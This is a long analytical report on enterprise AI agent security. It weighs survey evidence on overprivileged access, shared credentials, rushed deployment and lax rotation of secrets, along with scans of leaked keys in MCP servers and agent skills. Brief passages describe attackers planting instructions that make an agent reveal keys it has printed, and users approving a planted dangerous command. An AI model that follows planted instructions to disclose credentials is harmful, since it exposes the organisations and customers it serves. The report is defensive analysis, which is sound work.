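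Gravitee's 88% includes both confirmed and suspected incidents. In Teleport's survey, suspected incidents made up about 40% of the combined total. If the same were true of Gravitee's respondents, about 52% would have had a confirmed incident. Gravitee's survey also covered data privacy, and its examples include agents that acted on outdated information. Many firms would call that a mistake rather than a security incident.

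Company size explains most of the difference between the VentureBeat and EMA surveys, both of which counted near-misses. In VentureBeat's survey, 63% of firms with more than 1,000 employees reported an incident or near-miss, compared with 49% of smaller firms. The rate for larger firms is close to the 65% in EMA's survey of firms that size. However, VentureBeat's 63% has a margin of error of about 16 points because it is based on only about 36 firms.

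CSA's survey for Token Security is harder to explain. No respondent reported an incident without material business impact, so the whole 65% should be comparable to EMA's 29%. CSA surveyed organisations of various sizes, so its sample should, if anything, have had fewer incidents than EMA's large firms. Respondents may have left out harmless incidents, but that would make the 65% even more surprising. The questionnaire may instead have listed several kinds of harm, and respondents with minor incidents may have ticked the closest one.

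### Whether firms stopped isolating their riskiest agents

Of these sources, only VentureBeat asked about the isolation of high-risk agents. In the second quarter, 30% of firms said they kept their highest-risk agents in sandboxes, compared with 18% in the third.

The later sample had about 110 firms, judging from other figures. VentureBeat reports that four out of five firms with a unique identity for each agent did not isolate their high-risk agents. If the 11 that did are the remaining fifth, about 55 firms had unique identities, and these were 49% of the sample.

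The 12-point fall, between samples of 107 and 110, has a margin of error of about 11 points. If the true rate had not changed, two random samples would differ by at least 12 points about once in 25 times, so the fall is just statistically significant by the usual standard. But VentureBeat also reported incidents, enforcement and identities in both waves, and across four measures the chance of at least one change that large by luck is about 15%.

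Two other measures moved even further, and in the opposite direction. The share of firms that enforced permissions while agents ran rose from 49% to 65%, and the share with unique identities rose from 32% to 49%. Those changes are unlikely to be due to chance. A different mix of respondents or a change in wording would explain all three changes more easily than rapid improvement would, because it would be odd for companies to introduce identities and permissions while removing their sandboxes.

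VentureBeat's other figures show how unstable such comparisons can be. In VentureBeat's April–May survey, 26% of firms used OpenAI's security controls. The figure was 51% in June, after VentureBeat changed the question to count every tool a firm had. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a related survey. In July, 75% of firms let agents make some changes to live systems without human review or planned to within a year, compared with 56% in August. Few companies could have changed their plans that much in a month.

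The evidence that isolation is low is therefore stronger than the evidence that it fell. If companies shared only where it was efficient, they would isolate their most dangerous agents first, but in both waves at least two thirds of firms did not report isolating even those. This suggests that many firms spend too little on isolation, though a firm's riskiest agent might still be fairly harmless or already have very narrow permissions.

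### How Teleport arrived at 4.5

In Teleport's (2026) survey, 76% of companies whose AI systems had too much access had had or suspected an incident, compared with 17% of those that applied least privilege. Teleport announced that the first group had "4.5x more security incidents", which is roughly the ratio of those two percentages. But the percentages can't show how many incidents each group had, because a company with one incident counts the same as a company with twenty.

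The way Teleport divided the companies is a larger problem. It asked respondents how their AI systems' access compared with that of a human doing the same task, and 51% said it was slightly greater and 19% significantly greater. If these 70% were the overprivileged group, the incident rate for the whole sample should be 0.70 × 76% + 0.30 × 17%, or about 58%, which is close to the 59% Teleport reports. Teleport therefore seems to have treated "more access than a human" as "more access than needed".

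An agent can have more access than any employee without having more than it needs. At the example firm, each employee might handle customers in one region while the support agent answers tickets from every region, so the agent may need all of its extra access. An agent with the same access as an overprivileged employee would be counted in the least-privilege group, even if it needs less. That could be common, because at least half of employees at the investment bank mentioned earlier had too much access.

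The small sample does not explain the result. The least-privilege group would have had about 61 companies, and only about ten of them reported an incident. Allowing for sampling error alone, the overprivileged group's true incident rate could be about 2.5 to 8 times as high. The suspected incidents do not explain the result either. If all 49 or so companies with only a suspected incident were in the overprivileged group, its rate of confirmed incidents would be about 42%, still roughly 2.5 times the other group's 17%.

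Pitts (2026) goes further in *2026 Research*, an article on Teleport's website, and says that least privilege "can reduce AI-related incident rates by up to 4.5x". That would be true only if the difference in access caused the whole difference in incidents. But the survey asked about both at the same time, so an incident could also have affected the answer about access. A company that has just traced a deleted database to an AI system will have looked closely at what that system could do, so it is more likely to report excess access. A company without an incident may never have checked. Conversely, some companies tighten access after an incident. The survey would then count them as least-privilege companies that had an incident, which would make least privilege look less effective than it is.

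Differences in how well companies detect incidents could also bias the result in either direction. A company with poor logs may miss both incidents and excess permissions, so it may report no incidents and believe that its AI has suitable access. Such companies would make the least-privilege group look safer. But companies that really do apply least privilege probably also keep better logs, so they would notice incidents that others miss, which would make the group look less safe.

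Larger companies have more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of causing an incident in a year. The chance of at least one incident would be 23% at a company with five agents and 92% at a company with 50. If larger companies also gave their agents broader access, companies with overprivileged AI would be more likely to report an incident even if the access didn't make any agent riskier. Teleport surveyed people at companies with 500 to more than 10,000 employees, and its report does not compare companies of similar size.

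Teleport also used a broad category of "AI" that included machine-to-machine communication, compliance automation and chatbots that answer questions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*. A company that only uses AI to search its documents has little reason to give it much access, and little chance of an incident in which AI changes a live system.

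However, if access had no effect, a single hidden factor such as heavy use of AI could produce the whole ratio only if it were at least 4.5 times as common in the overprivileged group and also made an incident at least 4.5 times as likely. The other differences Teleport reports are smaller. Incident rates ranged from 36% to 84% across industries, a ratio of 2.3, and were 2.2 times as high at companies confident in their AI as at others. Least privilege may therefore prevent some incidents, as its mechanism would suggest, but Teleport's data can't show how many. A better study would record each company's permissions first and then count incidents per agent over the following year.

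### Shared credentials and incidents

VentureBeat's second-quarter survey allows a more direct comparison on isolation. Of the 74 firms with some credential sharing, 47 (63.5%) had had an incident or near-miss, compared with 9 of the 22 firms (40.9%) where every agent had its own identity.

The gap of about 23 points has a margin of error of about 23 points, so it could be close to zero or as large as 46. VentureBeat says the difference "suggests significance", but it falls just short of statistical significance by the usual standard. VentureBeat also acknowledges that the second group is small and that the link may not be causal.

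Company size and reverse causation could distort this comparison just as they could distort Teleport's. Separate identities make incidents easier to trace, so differences in detection are more likely to hide part of a real difference. A yes-or-no question about incidents also cannot measure the main benefit of separate identities, which is limiting the damage.

### Findings that hold across sponsors

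Three surveys with different sponsors give similar figures for excess access, although their questions differed. In EMA's survey, 67.3% of respondents said their agents received something other than least privilege. The largest group, 38.1%, gave agents broad access and reviewed it periodically, while 7.9% rarely or never reviewed it. Nearly 11% gave an agent all the permissions of the person who deployed it, and almost 9% had no consistent process. In Teleport's survey, 70% said AI had more access than a human would, and in CSA's survey with Aembit, 74% said agents often receive more access than they need.

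All three sponsors sell access-control products, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if one of them stood to gain from the opposite result. But the respondents had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own companies. VentureBeat, which does not sell such products, found that about half of firms did not report enforcing narrow permissions while agents ran. That share fell to about a third in its later survey wave.

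Credential sharing is also common across surveys with different sponsors. VentureBeat found it in roughly two thirds of firms in both waves of its survey. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey with Aembit, 43% of organisations used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents use human identities. Some did both, so between 43% and 74% did at least one. In its survey with Strata, shared service accounts were among the most common ways for agents to log in. *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), by Okta, another identity company, draws on a survey of more than 300 security executives and describes organisations that rely on shared credentials with broad permissions. The surveys do not show how much of this sharing is due to licence fees, setup work or habit.

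Executives also tend to be more confident than their own answers justify. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said they applied least privilege, so at least 61% were confident without applying it. In the survey for Token Security, 68% were highly confident that they could see all their agents, but 82% had discovered unknown ones in the past year, so at least half were in both groups. Companies that misjudge their agents' access this way are also likely to underestimate their losses from an incident and so spend too little on isolation.

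## Evidence that deployment deadlines come before controls

A company may spend too little on isolation because it misjudges the risk, or because it understands the risk but is in a hurry. Surveys suggest that companies often deploy AI first and limit its access later, but most did not cover deadlines, so they are weaker evidence of the reason. Usage records from one coding agent show more directly that people skip security checks that interrupt their work. But security reviews have delayed or stopped agent projects at many companies, so skipping controls does not always get an agent into use sooner.

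### Deploying first and setting limits later

Illumio, which sells software that divides company networks into separate segments, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. When asked to name their two main controls for AI, only a quarter chose explicit limits on what an agent may do, the least common answer. Yet 69% said limiting AI's access mattered more than trying to predict every threat, according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026).

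The 62% figure is hard to interpret. "AI tools" can include chatbots with little access to anything, and "the right safeguards" could mean a written policy or a sandbox. People also tend to agree with survey statements. The low ranking of explicit limits does not show that companies reject isolation, because containment from outside the AI was among the most popular controls. Companies that chose containment may already keep their agents in sandboxes.

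Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio vice president, explains the results by saying that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that "no one wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful". He says companies plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, but "that day rarely comes". His explanation is plausible because an agent with too little access fails visibly, but it is a vendor's interpretation, and the published answers do not include companies' own reasons for postponing limits.

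Deadline pressure should ease after the launch, but the fear of breaking a useful agent, which is Nandakumara's explanation, may grow as more people depend on the agent. A company could compare the two explanations by counting the permissions its teams removed in the six months after each launch. If they removed many, the deadline was probably the main obstacle, while almost no removals would fit Nandakumara's explanation better.

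Some companies may be knowingly trading security for speed. In Illumio's survey, 56% of respondents said they would accept more cyber risk than a year earlier. That could be sensible if AI brings large gains, but respondents may not have counted the losses their customers would bear.

Syskit, which sells tools for managing access in Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 people responsible for the software at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that only 43% had completed a thorough review of permissions before deploying AI tools in Microsoft 365. The rest had done a partial review or none.

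Poireault describes the 43% both as a share of respondents and as a share of organisations with agents. If it covers all respondents, including the 24% that had not deployed or piloted such tools, the share among those that had could be as high as 57%. Even then, more than four in ten of those organisations deployed or piloted them without a full review. The work a review requires may be part of the reason, since 55% of respondents would need a day or longer just to produce a complete report of who can access sensitive data.

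The most direct survey evidence about speed comes from Economist Enterprise, in research supported by Rubrik, a data security company. Of more than 800 business decision-makers, 90% said they deployed agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them, according to a release carried by the newswire AAP. The release attributes this to competitive pressure. All the respondents already had agents in live use, so the sample excluded companies that had held off on deploying them.

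### Budgets and responsibility

Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and online fraud, surveyed 300 business leaders in February 2026. On average, 6% of their security budgets went to risks from AI agents, although 97% of the leaders expected a serious incident involving an agent within a year. Stojan (2026) reported these figures in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, a contributor article in VentureBeat.

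Whether 6% is too little depends on the budget and the possible losses. In the earlier example, a firm that bore the whole loss from a breach would do best to spend about $145,000 on protection. A 6% share would cover that only if the firm's total security budget were at least $2.4 million. Some of the 6% may also go towards stopping fraud by outsiders' agents, which would leave less for isolating the company's own. The figure does not show how quickly companies deploy agents, because a company that deploys slowly could also spend 6%.

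Some agents may lack controls because nobody has decided who should set them. *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey of more than 300 security professionals by Zeltser and Sounil Yu. Agent identities were among respondents' greatest worries but also among the assets least likely to have controls of their own. Zeltser notes that security teams are under pressure to support agent rollouts, and that many rely on general security tools they already have.

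About one in eight respondents said their organisation had not established who was accountable for AI security. This small group was about twice as likely as respondents whose security chief was accountable to report no dedicated controls for any AI asset. Delaying a launch would not help much at a company where nobody is responsible for AI security.

### When a company ordered twice the output

A company that speeds up its work may run short of people to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a target for engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts) within twelve months. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early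 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of pull requests that reviewers commented on fell from 39% to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many in total. Each reviewer therefore commented on about as many as before, or slightly more. The number of pull requests with no human review grew to about nine times what it had been.

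The study shows that human review did not keep up with output at this company, but not that the order to double output was the cause. Output changed little when the company announced the target. It rose as developers started using AI and then used it more, so review might have fallen behind even without the target. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so its experience may not be typical.

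He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that the company later reversed, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure would probably miss weak isolation, because code that uses an overly broad key still works and nobody has a reason to reverse it. The researchers did not study credentials or permissions, though a similar shortage could affect permission reviews. If the example firm tripled its number of agents but increased its number of reviewers by only 50%, each reviewer would have twice as many agents to check.

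### How users treat permission requests

Usage records avoid some of the problems with surveys. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action by default. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that newer users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

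Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives later figures. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users had either used that setting or told the program to stop asking about certain commands.

Users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw, though that rate alone does not show that they were careless. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request partway through each session.

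Only 13.6% of the testers refused the dangerous request. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Repetition seems to have made people less careful, but most missed the danger even at the start. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than employees would be. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was introducing an automated check to replace most of these requests.

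Users pay more attention to some other decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. A bad plan wastes the user's own time, but the harm from a bad command may fall on the employer or its customers.

Other usage data are more reassuring. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so some had probably switched from approving every step to watching for problems. Among agents that customers built on Anthropic's models, 80% of actions came from those that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. However, a language model classified the safeguards from limited information, and a single safeguard may be weak.

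These data are better evidence about repeated interruptions than about separate identities, which a team sets up once. Anthropic also does not say how many of the sessions without permission checks ran in a sandbox, where a dangerous command would do less damage. But missing access can interrupt work too, as 12% of the stops Claude Code initiated were to request missing credentials or access. A developer who wants to avoid those stops can give the agent broader access at the start.

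### Projects that security reviews stopped

Security concerns can also delay or stop agent deployments. In EMA's survey for Cequence, 67.8% of respondents said that a security or governance review had done so, according to SecureWorld. A survey of cybersecurity staff by Apono, which sells access management, found a figure of 98%, according to 24x7 Magazine, but that figure combines delays, smaller projects and added review steps, some of which may have taken little time. Apono's figure is compatible with the 90% in the Rubrik-supported survey, because a company can slow down a deployment and still deploy agents faster than its security team can check them.

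EMA also asked about pilot projects. Mascellino reports that companies had paused indefinitely or discontinued 30% of agent pilots (Cequence Security puts this figure at 31%), and that security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of stalls.

The 30% or 31% seems to be a share of respondents, not of pilots. According to TechInformed, EMA asked respondents what had happened to most of their pilots that did not reach production. Of those respondents, 19% said they had paused them indefinitely, 12% had discontinued them, and another 12% had restarted them from scratch.

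The 48.5% appears to come from a larger group than the 62 to 64 respondents who had mostly paused or discontinued their pilots, because no whole number of them makes that percentage. It matches 98 of all 202 respondents, so EMA may have asked everyone what causes pilots to stall. If so, about half named security concerns, and 22.3% named gaps in identity and access management. Either way, security is a common reason for pilots to stall, but the survey can't establish how many pilots security concerns stopped.

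SecureWorld reports that most of these companies were still expanding their use of agents, with 46% scaling them across several departments and another 31% moving prototypes into production. Only 2.5% had paused deployment over risk or governance concerns. Chief information or technology officers approved deployments at 54.5% of the companies, and security chiefs did so at 15.8%. Companies may therefore hold back individual projects without slowing deployment overall.

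Mascellino reports that companies left many stalled pilots in place with credentials and access to live systems. Even when a company stops a project for security reasons, it can leave behind working credentials that nobody monitors.

### When the safer route is faster

Weak controls can delay a launch if someone checks them before the agent goes live. Suppose the example firm's support team builds a pilot using a key that nine other agents share. The pilot works, but a security reviewer notices that the key also gives access to the refund system. Just before the launch, the team has to create a separate identity, work out which permissions the agent needs, and repeat its tests. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, argues that adding oversight later is likely to be slower and more expensive than including it from the start.

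But the team may still expect to save time by sharing the key. Suppose sharing takes one day of work, setting up a separate identity takes six, and failing a review adds 15. If *q* is the chance of failing, sharing takes 1 + 15*q* days on average, which is more than six only if *q* is above one third. If the firm has no review, or lets managers overrule it to meet a launch date, sharing is faster.

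A shared platform for issuing identities could make isolation faster even without a review. The security team would approve templates for common kinds of agent. Each template would have to include suitably narrow permissions, or teams would still have to work them out themselves, as administrators did after Salesforce introduced its free licences. A product team would choose a template and automatically receive a separate identity. If this took half a day, it would be quicker than reusing the old key.

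Suppose the platform takes 60 days to build and agents that use it always pass review. If agents with shared keys also always passed, the platform would save only half a day per agent and would need 120 agents to make up the 60 days. If one in five failed, an agent with shared keys would take four days on average. The platform would then save 3.5 days per agent and make up the time after 18 agents, well below the example firm's 50. No single product team would save enough time to justify building it alone, so the firm would probably have to fund it centrally.

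The evidence that a safer route can also be faster is mainly about approvals, not identities. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted Anthropic's automated check because frequent permission requests were pushing engineers to bypass checks entirely. It blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Among Anthropic's business customers, people who used the check produced about 25% more pull requests. But they may already have been more productive, as early adopters of AI tools were at the company He and colleagues studied.

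A company could test an identity platform more reliably by giving it to some teams several months before others. It could then compare how long each team took to launch an agent before and after getting access. Launch times for the teams still without access would help separate the platform's effect from other changes during those months.

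## How organisations store and rotate secrets for agents

The quickest way to give an agent access to a system is to paste a key into a configuration file. This takes a minute or two, but the key then works until someone revokes it, which gets harder as more agents depend on it. A 2025 scan of public code found more than 2,000 working keys in configuration files for MCP servers alone. In a 2026 survey, only 8% of organisations replaced more than three quarters of their machine credentials every 90 days.

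### From creation to revocation

Someone has to create a credential, store it and deliver it to the agent. Later, someone replaces it on a schedule (rotation) or cancels it (revocation). The three main methods divide this work differently.

| Step | Key in a configuration file | Key in a secrets manager | Short-lived credential for a verified program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | A developer copies a key from a settings page | A developer copies a key, or the manager creates one | An issuing service creates one on request |
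| Storage | Readable text in every copy of the file | Encrypted, in one place | No long-lived key to store |
| Delivery | The program reads the file | The program logs in and fetches the key | The issuer checks the program, then sends the credential |
| Use by a thief | Until someone revokes the key | Until someone revokes the key | Until the credential expires |
| Rotation | Edit every copy | Change one entry and check that every agent picks it up | Automatic |
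| Revocation | Cancel the key and repair everything that used it | The same, with quicker repairs | Stop issuing and let the last credential expire |

A developer at the example firm who creates a database key for the support agent can save time by giving it broad permissions instead of working out which ones the agent needs. Setup instructions may also lead the developer to use a static key. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets, reports that setup guides for popular MCP servers show keys in configuration files or on the command line. MCP has supported OAuth since March 2025, but *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by Trail of Bits, explains that many tools still ask for long-term keys because some of the services behind these servers don't support OAuth.

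Storing the key in a file also saves the developer from learning a new tool. In *It Should Be Easy but*, Neil, Mungara and colleagues (2025) watched 21 computer science master's students each use one of three secrets managers for the first time. All of them stored a key and read it back, taking 11 minutes on average. Passing the key to a program required a single command, but three students had not managed it after 30 minutes, and 14 tried methods the documentation did not recommend. This task took 16 minutes on average, counting the three failures as 30 minutes each.

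At $100 an hour, the two tasks would cost about $46 in engineering time. The students could not use AI assistants, so a developer today might be faster. Learning the tool therefore costs little, although a company also has to pay for the secrets manager and run it.

Copying a file also copies any key stored in it, and some copies leave the company. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* describes how customers who connect third-party security products to Microsoft's Security Copilot hand over passwords, API keys or OAuth client secrets, which Microsoft stores on its own servers.

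Delivering a secret to an agent creates further copies of it. Astrix, a company that sells security for machine identities, found that 79% of API keys in the MCP servers it studied arrived through environment variables, which other programs can inherit. Developers also print keys to the screen while testing and forget to remove the command. Agent software usually passes printed output to the language model, so an attacker can get the key by planting an instruction for the model to reveal it. A secrets manager doesn't prevent this, because a program can still print a key after fetching it from the manager.

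Some secrets managers keep a key away from the model by adding it to each request after the request leaves the agent. But anyone who obtains the key can still use it, as Ganesan (2026) points out in *Agent Authenticator*. Ganesan proposes keeping private keys in secure hardware and issuing access tokens that work only with the matching key. That would make a copied token useless, but Ganesan has not yet built a full version.

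Organisations can replace stored keys with short-lived credentials, issued after a check on the program itself. GitGuardian recommends SPIFFE, an open standard for this approach. An issuing service checks details such as which server the program runs on and under which account, compares them with a list that an administrator has approved, and sends a credential if they match. The developer has no key to paste, but someone has to run the issuing service and maintain the list. Ganesan notes that such systems are poorly suited to developers' laptops and don't provide for a human approver.

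When a key is due to be retired, deleting it from a file is quicker than revoking it, but anyone who already has a copy can still use it. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (2022), a review of practitioners' advice, notes that the deleted key also stays in the repository's history and recommends revoking it before deleting it.

### How agents share a key inside a secrets manager

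A secrets manager controls who may fetch a key but does not limit how many agents may share it. The example firm could give each of its 50 agents a separate login to the manager and still let ten of them fetch the same database password. The manager's log would show ten names, but the database's log would show only one. If the security team blocked the support agent's login to the manager, the agent could keep using the password it had already fetched.

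To separate its agents, a firm needs a different database account for each one, or a secrets manager that creates a temporary account whenever an agent requests one. Some vendors charge more for either arrangement. Short-lived credentials don't guarantee separation. If ten agents run under one account on one server, and the credential issuer checks only the server and the account, it gives all ten the same identity.

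The agent also needs a way to log in to the secrets manager. If it uses a static token in a configuration file, anyone who steals the token can fetch every secret the agent is allowed to fetch. Cloud platforms can remove the need for a static token by confirming the identity of the programs they run.

A secrets manager can make sharing keys more attractive, because a team rotating a shared key changes a single entry instead of editing ten files. This removes much of the work that would have discouraged sharing, but it doesn't reduce the damage a leaked key can do.

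Of the problems that GitGuardian's product for managing machine identities flagged for its customers, 15.6% were duplicated secrets and 60.4% were secrets overdue for replacement. These are percentages of problems, not of secrets, so they do not show how many keys these companies share.

### What GitGuardian found on GitHub

GitGuardian scans new code that developers publish on GitHub. It detects known types of key by their patterns and uses machine learning to recognise less regular secrets, such as passwords. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new secrets. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, 81% more than in 2024. Part of that growth may reflect better detection, because GitGuardian added many detectors for AI services during the year.

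GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in files that configure MCP servers and confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it detected them. The other 91.2% include dead keys and keys that GitGuardian could not test, some of which may also have worked. Each provider's keys require a separate check, and GitGuardian has no check for many providers.

GitGuardian also retests old keys. Of the credentials it confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. This implies that owners cancelled fewer than one in ten of the surviving keys during 2025. A key that nobody cancels within the first few years seems likely to stay valid for a long time. One GitGuardian headline gives the 2026 figure as 64% of all secrets leaked in 2022, but it excludes keys that were already invalid or that GitGuardian could not test.

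Some of these keys probably belong to abandoned hobby projects whose owners have little to lose, and a company with a security team should do better. But private code may contain more secrets than public code, because developers expect only colleagues to read it. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Part of that gap may be due to size, since a larger repository has more chances to contain a key and a company's may be larger than a hobbyist's. Companies that let GitGuardian scan their internal code may also not be typical.

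Repository scans also miss keys that appear only in finished software. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) searched live websites for keys from 14 providers and found that most had entered during the build process, when software combines code and settings into the files that visitors download. According to GitGuardian, 28% of the incidents it recorded inside organisations began entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira.

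### Scans of MCP servers and agent skills

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) gives a much lower leak rate. The researchers scanned 5,659 example configurations on mcp.so, a directory of MCP servers, and found nine GitHub tokens. They tested each with one request for user information, and five still worked in July 2025. Some developers had misunderstood a template on the site and pasted in their own tokens.

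Nine tokens in 5,659 published configurations is a rate of about 0.16%, but that is weak evidence about companies' own files. A published example is meant to show other people where to put their keys, so it should contain a placeholder, whereas a configuration that runs an agent has to contain a real key or a way to fetch one.

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports Astrix's analysis of the credentials used by more than 5,200 open-source MCP servers. Without collecting any keys, Astrix found that 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static ones and 8.5% used OAuth. Astrix sells a remedy for static keys, so an independent count is useful.

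*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. Sending each one the protocol's opening message confirmed that 7,973 were live, and a manual check of 100 found one error.

| What the server required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
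| No credential | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

OAuth is much more common here than in Astrix's data, probably because the studies examined different things. Astrix read published code, much of which people run on their own computers with a key for an outside service. Zhou and colleagues tested what a caller needs to access a server over the internet. A server could require OAuth from its callers and still use one static key for the database behind it, so even the 30.45% may include servers whose agents share a key.

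Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues inspected were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer-record system, which let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth in detail and found at least one flaw in each. Strict company access controls forced them to exclude 316 servers, so the 119 probably leave out many of the best-protected systems. Internet scans also cannot reach servers that run only inside a company's network.

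A hosting company can change these figures through its defaults. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that no server hosted by Smithery, a directory and hosting service, allowed access without authentication, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere. Smithery puts an OAuth check in front of every server it hosts, so developers don't have to add one. But customers then depend on one company. GitGuardian found a flaw in Smithery's build system that exposed a single token with control over more than 3,000 hosted servers.

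*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. It found exposed credentials in 520 (3.1%) of 17,022 skills sampled at random from a marketplace of 170,226. Of those 520 skills, 437 exposed credentials through carelessness and 83 were malicious. Printed output and similar exposures made up 73.5% of the individual problems in the careless group.

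The researchers ran suspicious skills in a sandbox with fake keys to check for leaks. These tests show that a leak can happen, but not that anyone's real key still works. Of the 520 skills, 283 leaked in at least two of three ordinary runs. The other 237 leaked at most once in ordinary runs, but did leak when the researchers planted an instruction in material the skill read. After the researchers reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases involving hardcoded keys, but keys that developers had removed from the original repositories remained in more than 50 independent copies.

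These scans show that static keys are common in the tools companies use to build agents, and that some people publish the keys by mistake. The scans can't show how many companies let agents share a key, because a scanner detects the key but not the agents that use it.

### What the 92% in the SANS survey means

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, surveyed more than 500 of them, 85% in the United States. Its *2026 SANS State of Identity Threats & Defenses Survey Insights Event* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations "fail to rotate the majority" of their machine credentials on a 90-day cycle. ITPro's *Agent identity governance can't keeping up with adoption rates* leaves out "the majority", which makes it sound as if these organisations rotate no credentials on that cycle. The survey finding also depends on what respondents know about their organisations' practices.

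Even SANS's own wording seems too strong. Greene (2026), in *SANS 2026 ITDR Report*, writes that 8% of organisations rotate more than 75% of their machine credentials every 90 days, and that 59% rotate fewer than half. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* adds that 15% don't know their rate. If these groups don't overlap, the remaining 18% rotate between half and three quarters of their credentials, which is a majority or very close to one. The 92% figure appears to cover everyone outside the top 8%, including those who don't know.

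In the survey, 59% of organisations said they rotate fewer than half of their machine credentials each quarter. The share could be as high as 74% if the organisations that don't know their rotation rate are no better. Even the lower figure is poor. Greene says the survey's sponsors had no role in its design or analysis, which makes it more independent than most surveys on this subject.

The question covered all machine credentials, including those of backup programs and build systems, not only those of agents. It also counted all credentials equally, so a company that rotates its ten most powerful keys every week but never rotates 90 harmless ones would be among the 59%.

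### The cost of replacing a shared key

According to ITPro, SANS found that organisations often avoid rotation because they fear a new credential will break a service. To replace a shared key safely, a team has to find everything that uses it, create a second key, install it in each place, test each agent, and wait until nothing uses the old key before revoking it.

Finding the copies can be the hardest part, since agents that share a key look the same in the log. GitGuardian analysed data that malware had stolen from 6,943 machines, most of them build servers, and found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine. If the example firm's ten agents ran on ten such machines, one shared key could have 80 copies.

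Suppose a firm has 50 agents, creating and revoking a key takes ten minutes, and installing and testing it in each agent takes 20. Rotating a separate key for each agent then takes 25 hours. Rotating five shared keys takes 17.5 hours, because the firm still has to update all 50 agents. It also has to find out which agents use each shared key, and if that takes more than an hour and a half per key, sharing keys takes more labour than keeping them separate. At $100 an hour, rotating the separate keys four times a year would cost $10,000.

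The difference is greater in an emergency, when the team needs to replace only one key. Replacing a separate key takes half an hour. Replacing a shared key takes three and a half hours, plus the time to find every agent that uses it, and any agent the team overlooks stops working. If the chance of overlooking any one agent is 2%, the chance of breaking at least one of ten is about 18%.

The fear that rotating secrets will cause outages has some basis. *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* cites a 14-hour outage at Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2021, which followed an error in rotating a secret. In March 2025, Cloudflare's storage service rejected new data for 67 minutes because replacement credentials had gone to a test environment instead of the live one. But avoiding rotation is also risky. Microsoft had paused rotating some signing keys after an outage, which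 contributed to the 2023 theft of US government email.

Companies have an incentive to delay rotating keys. A failed rotation stops the company's own services at once, and everyone knows who caused it, whereas an old key may never do any harm, or may harm mainly customers.

### Whether rotation schedules matter

Some engineers would object that a 90-day schedule is the wrong target, and that short lifetimes and narrow permissions matter more. The arithmetic mostly supports them. If a thief steals a key at a random point in its 90-day life and uses it one day later, the chance that the firm has already replaced it is about 1.1%. Rotating every 30 days takes three times the labour and raises this chance only to 3.3%. A credential that lasts an hour would always have expired before the thief used it.

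Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a stolen key, even if the thief uses it immediately. The 2022 review describes an attacker who used a stolen Amazon key to start 140 servers and ran up a bill of $6,000 overnight. No practical rotation schedule would have prevented that, but denying the key permission to start servers would have.

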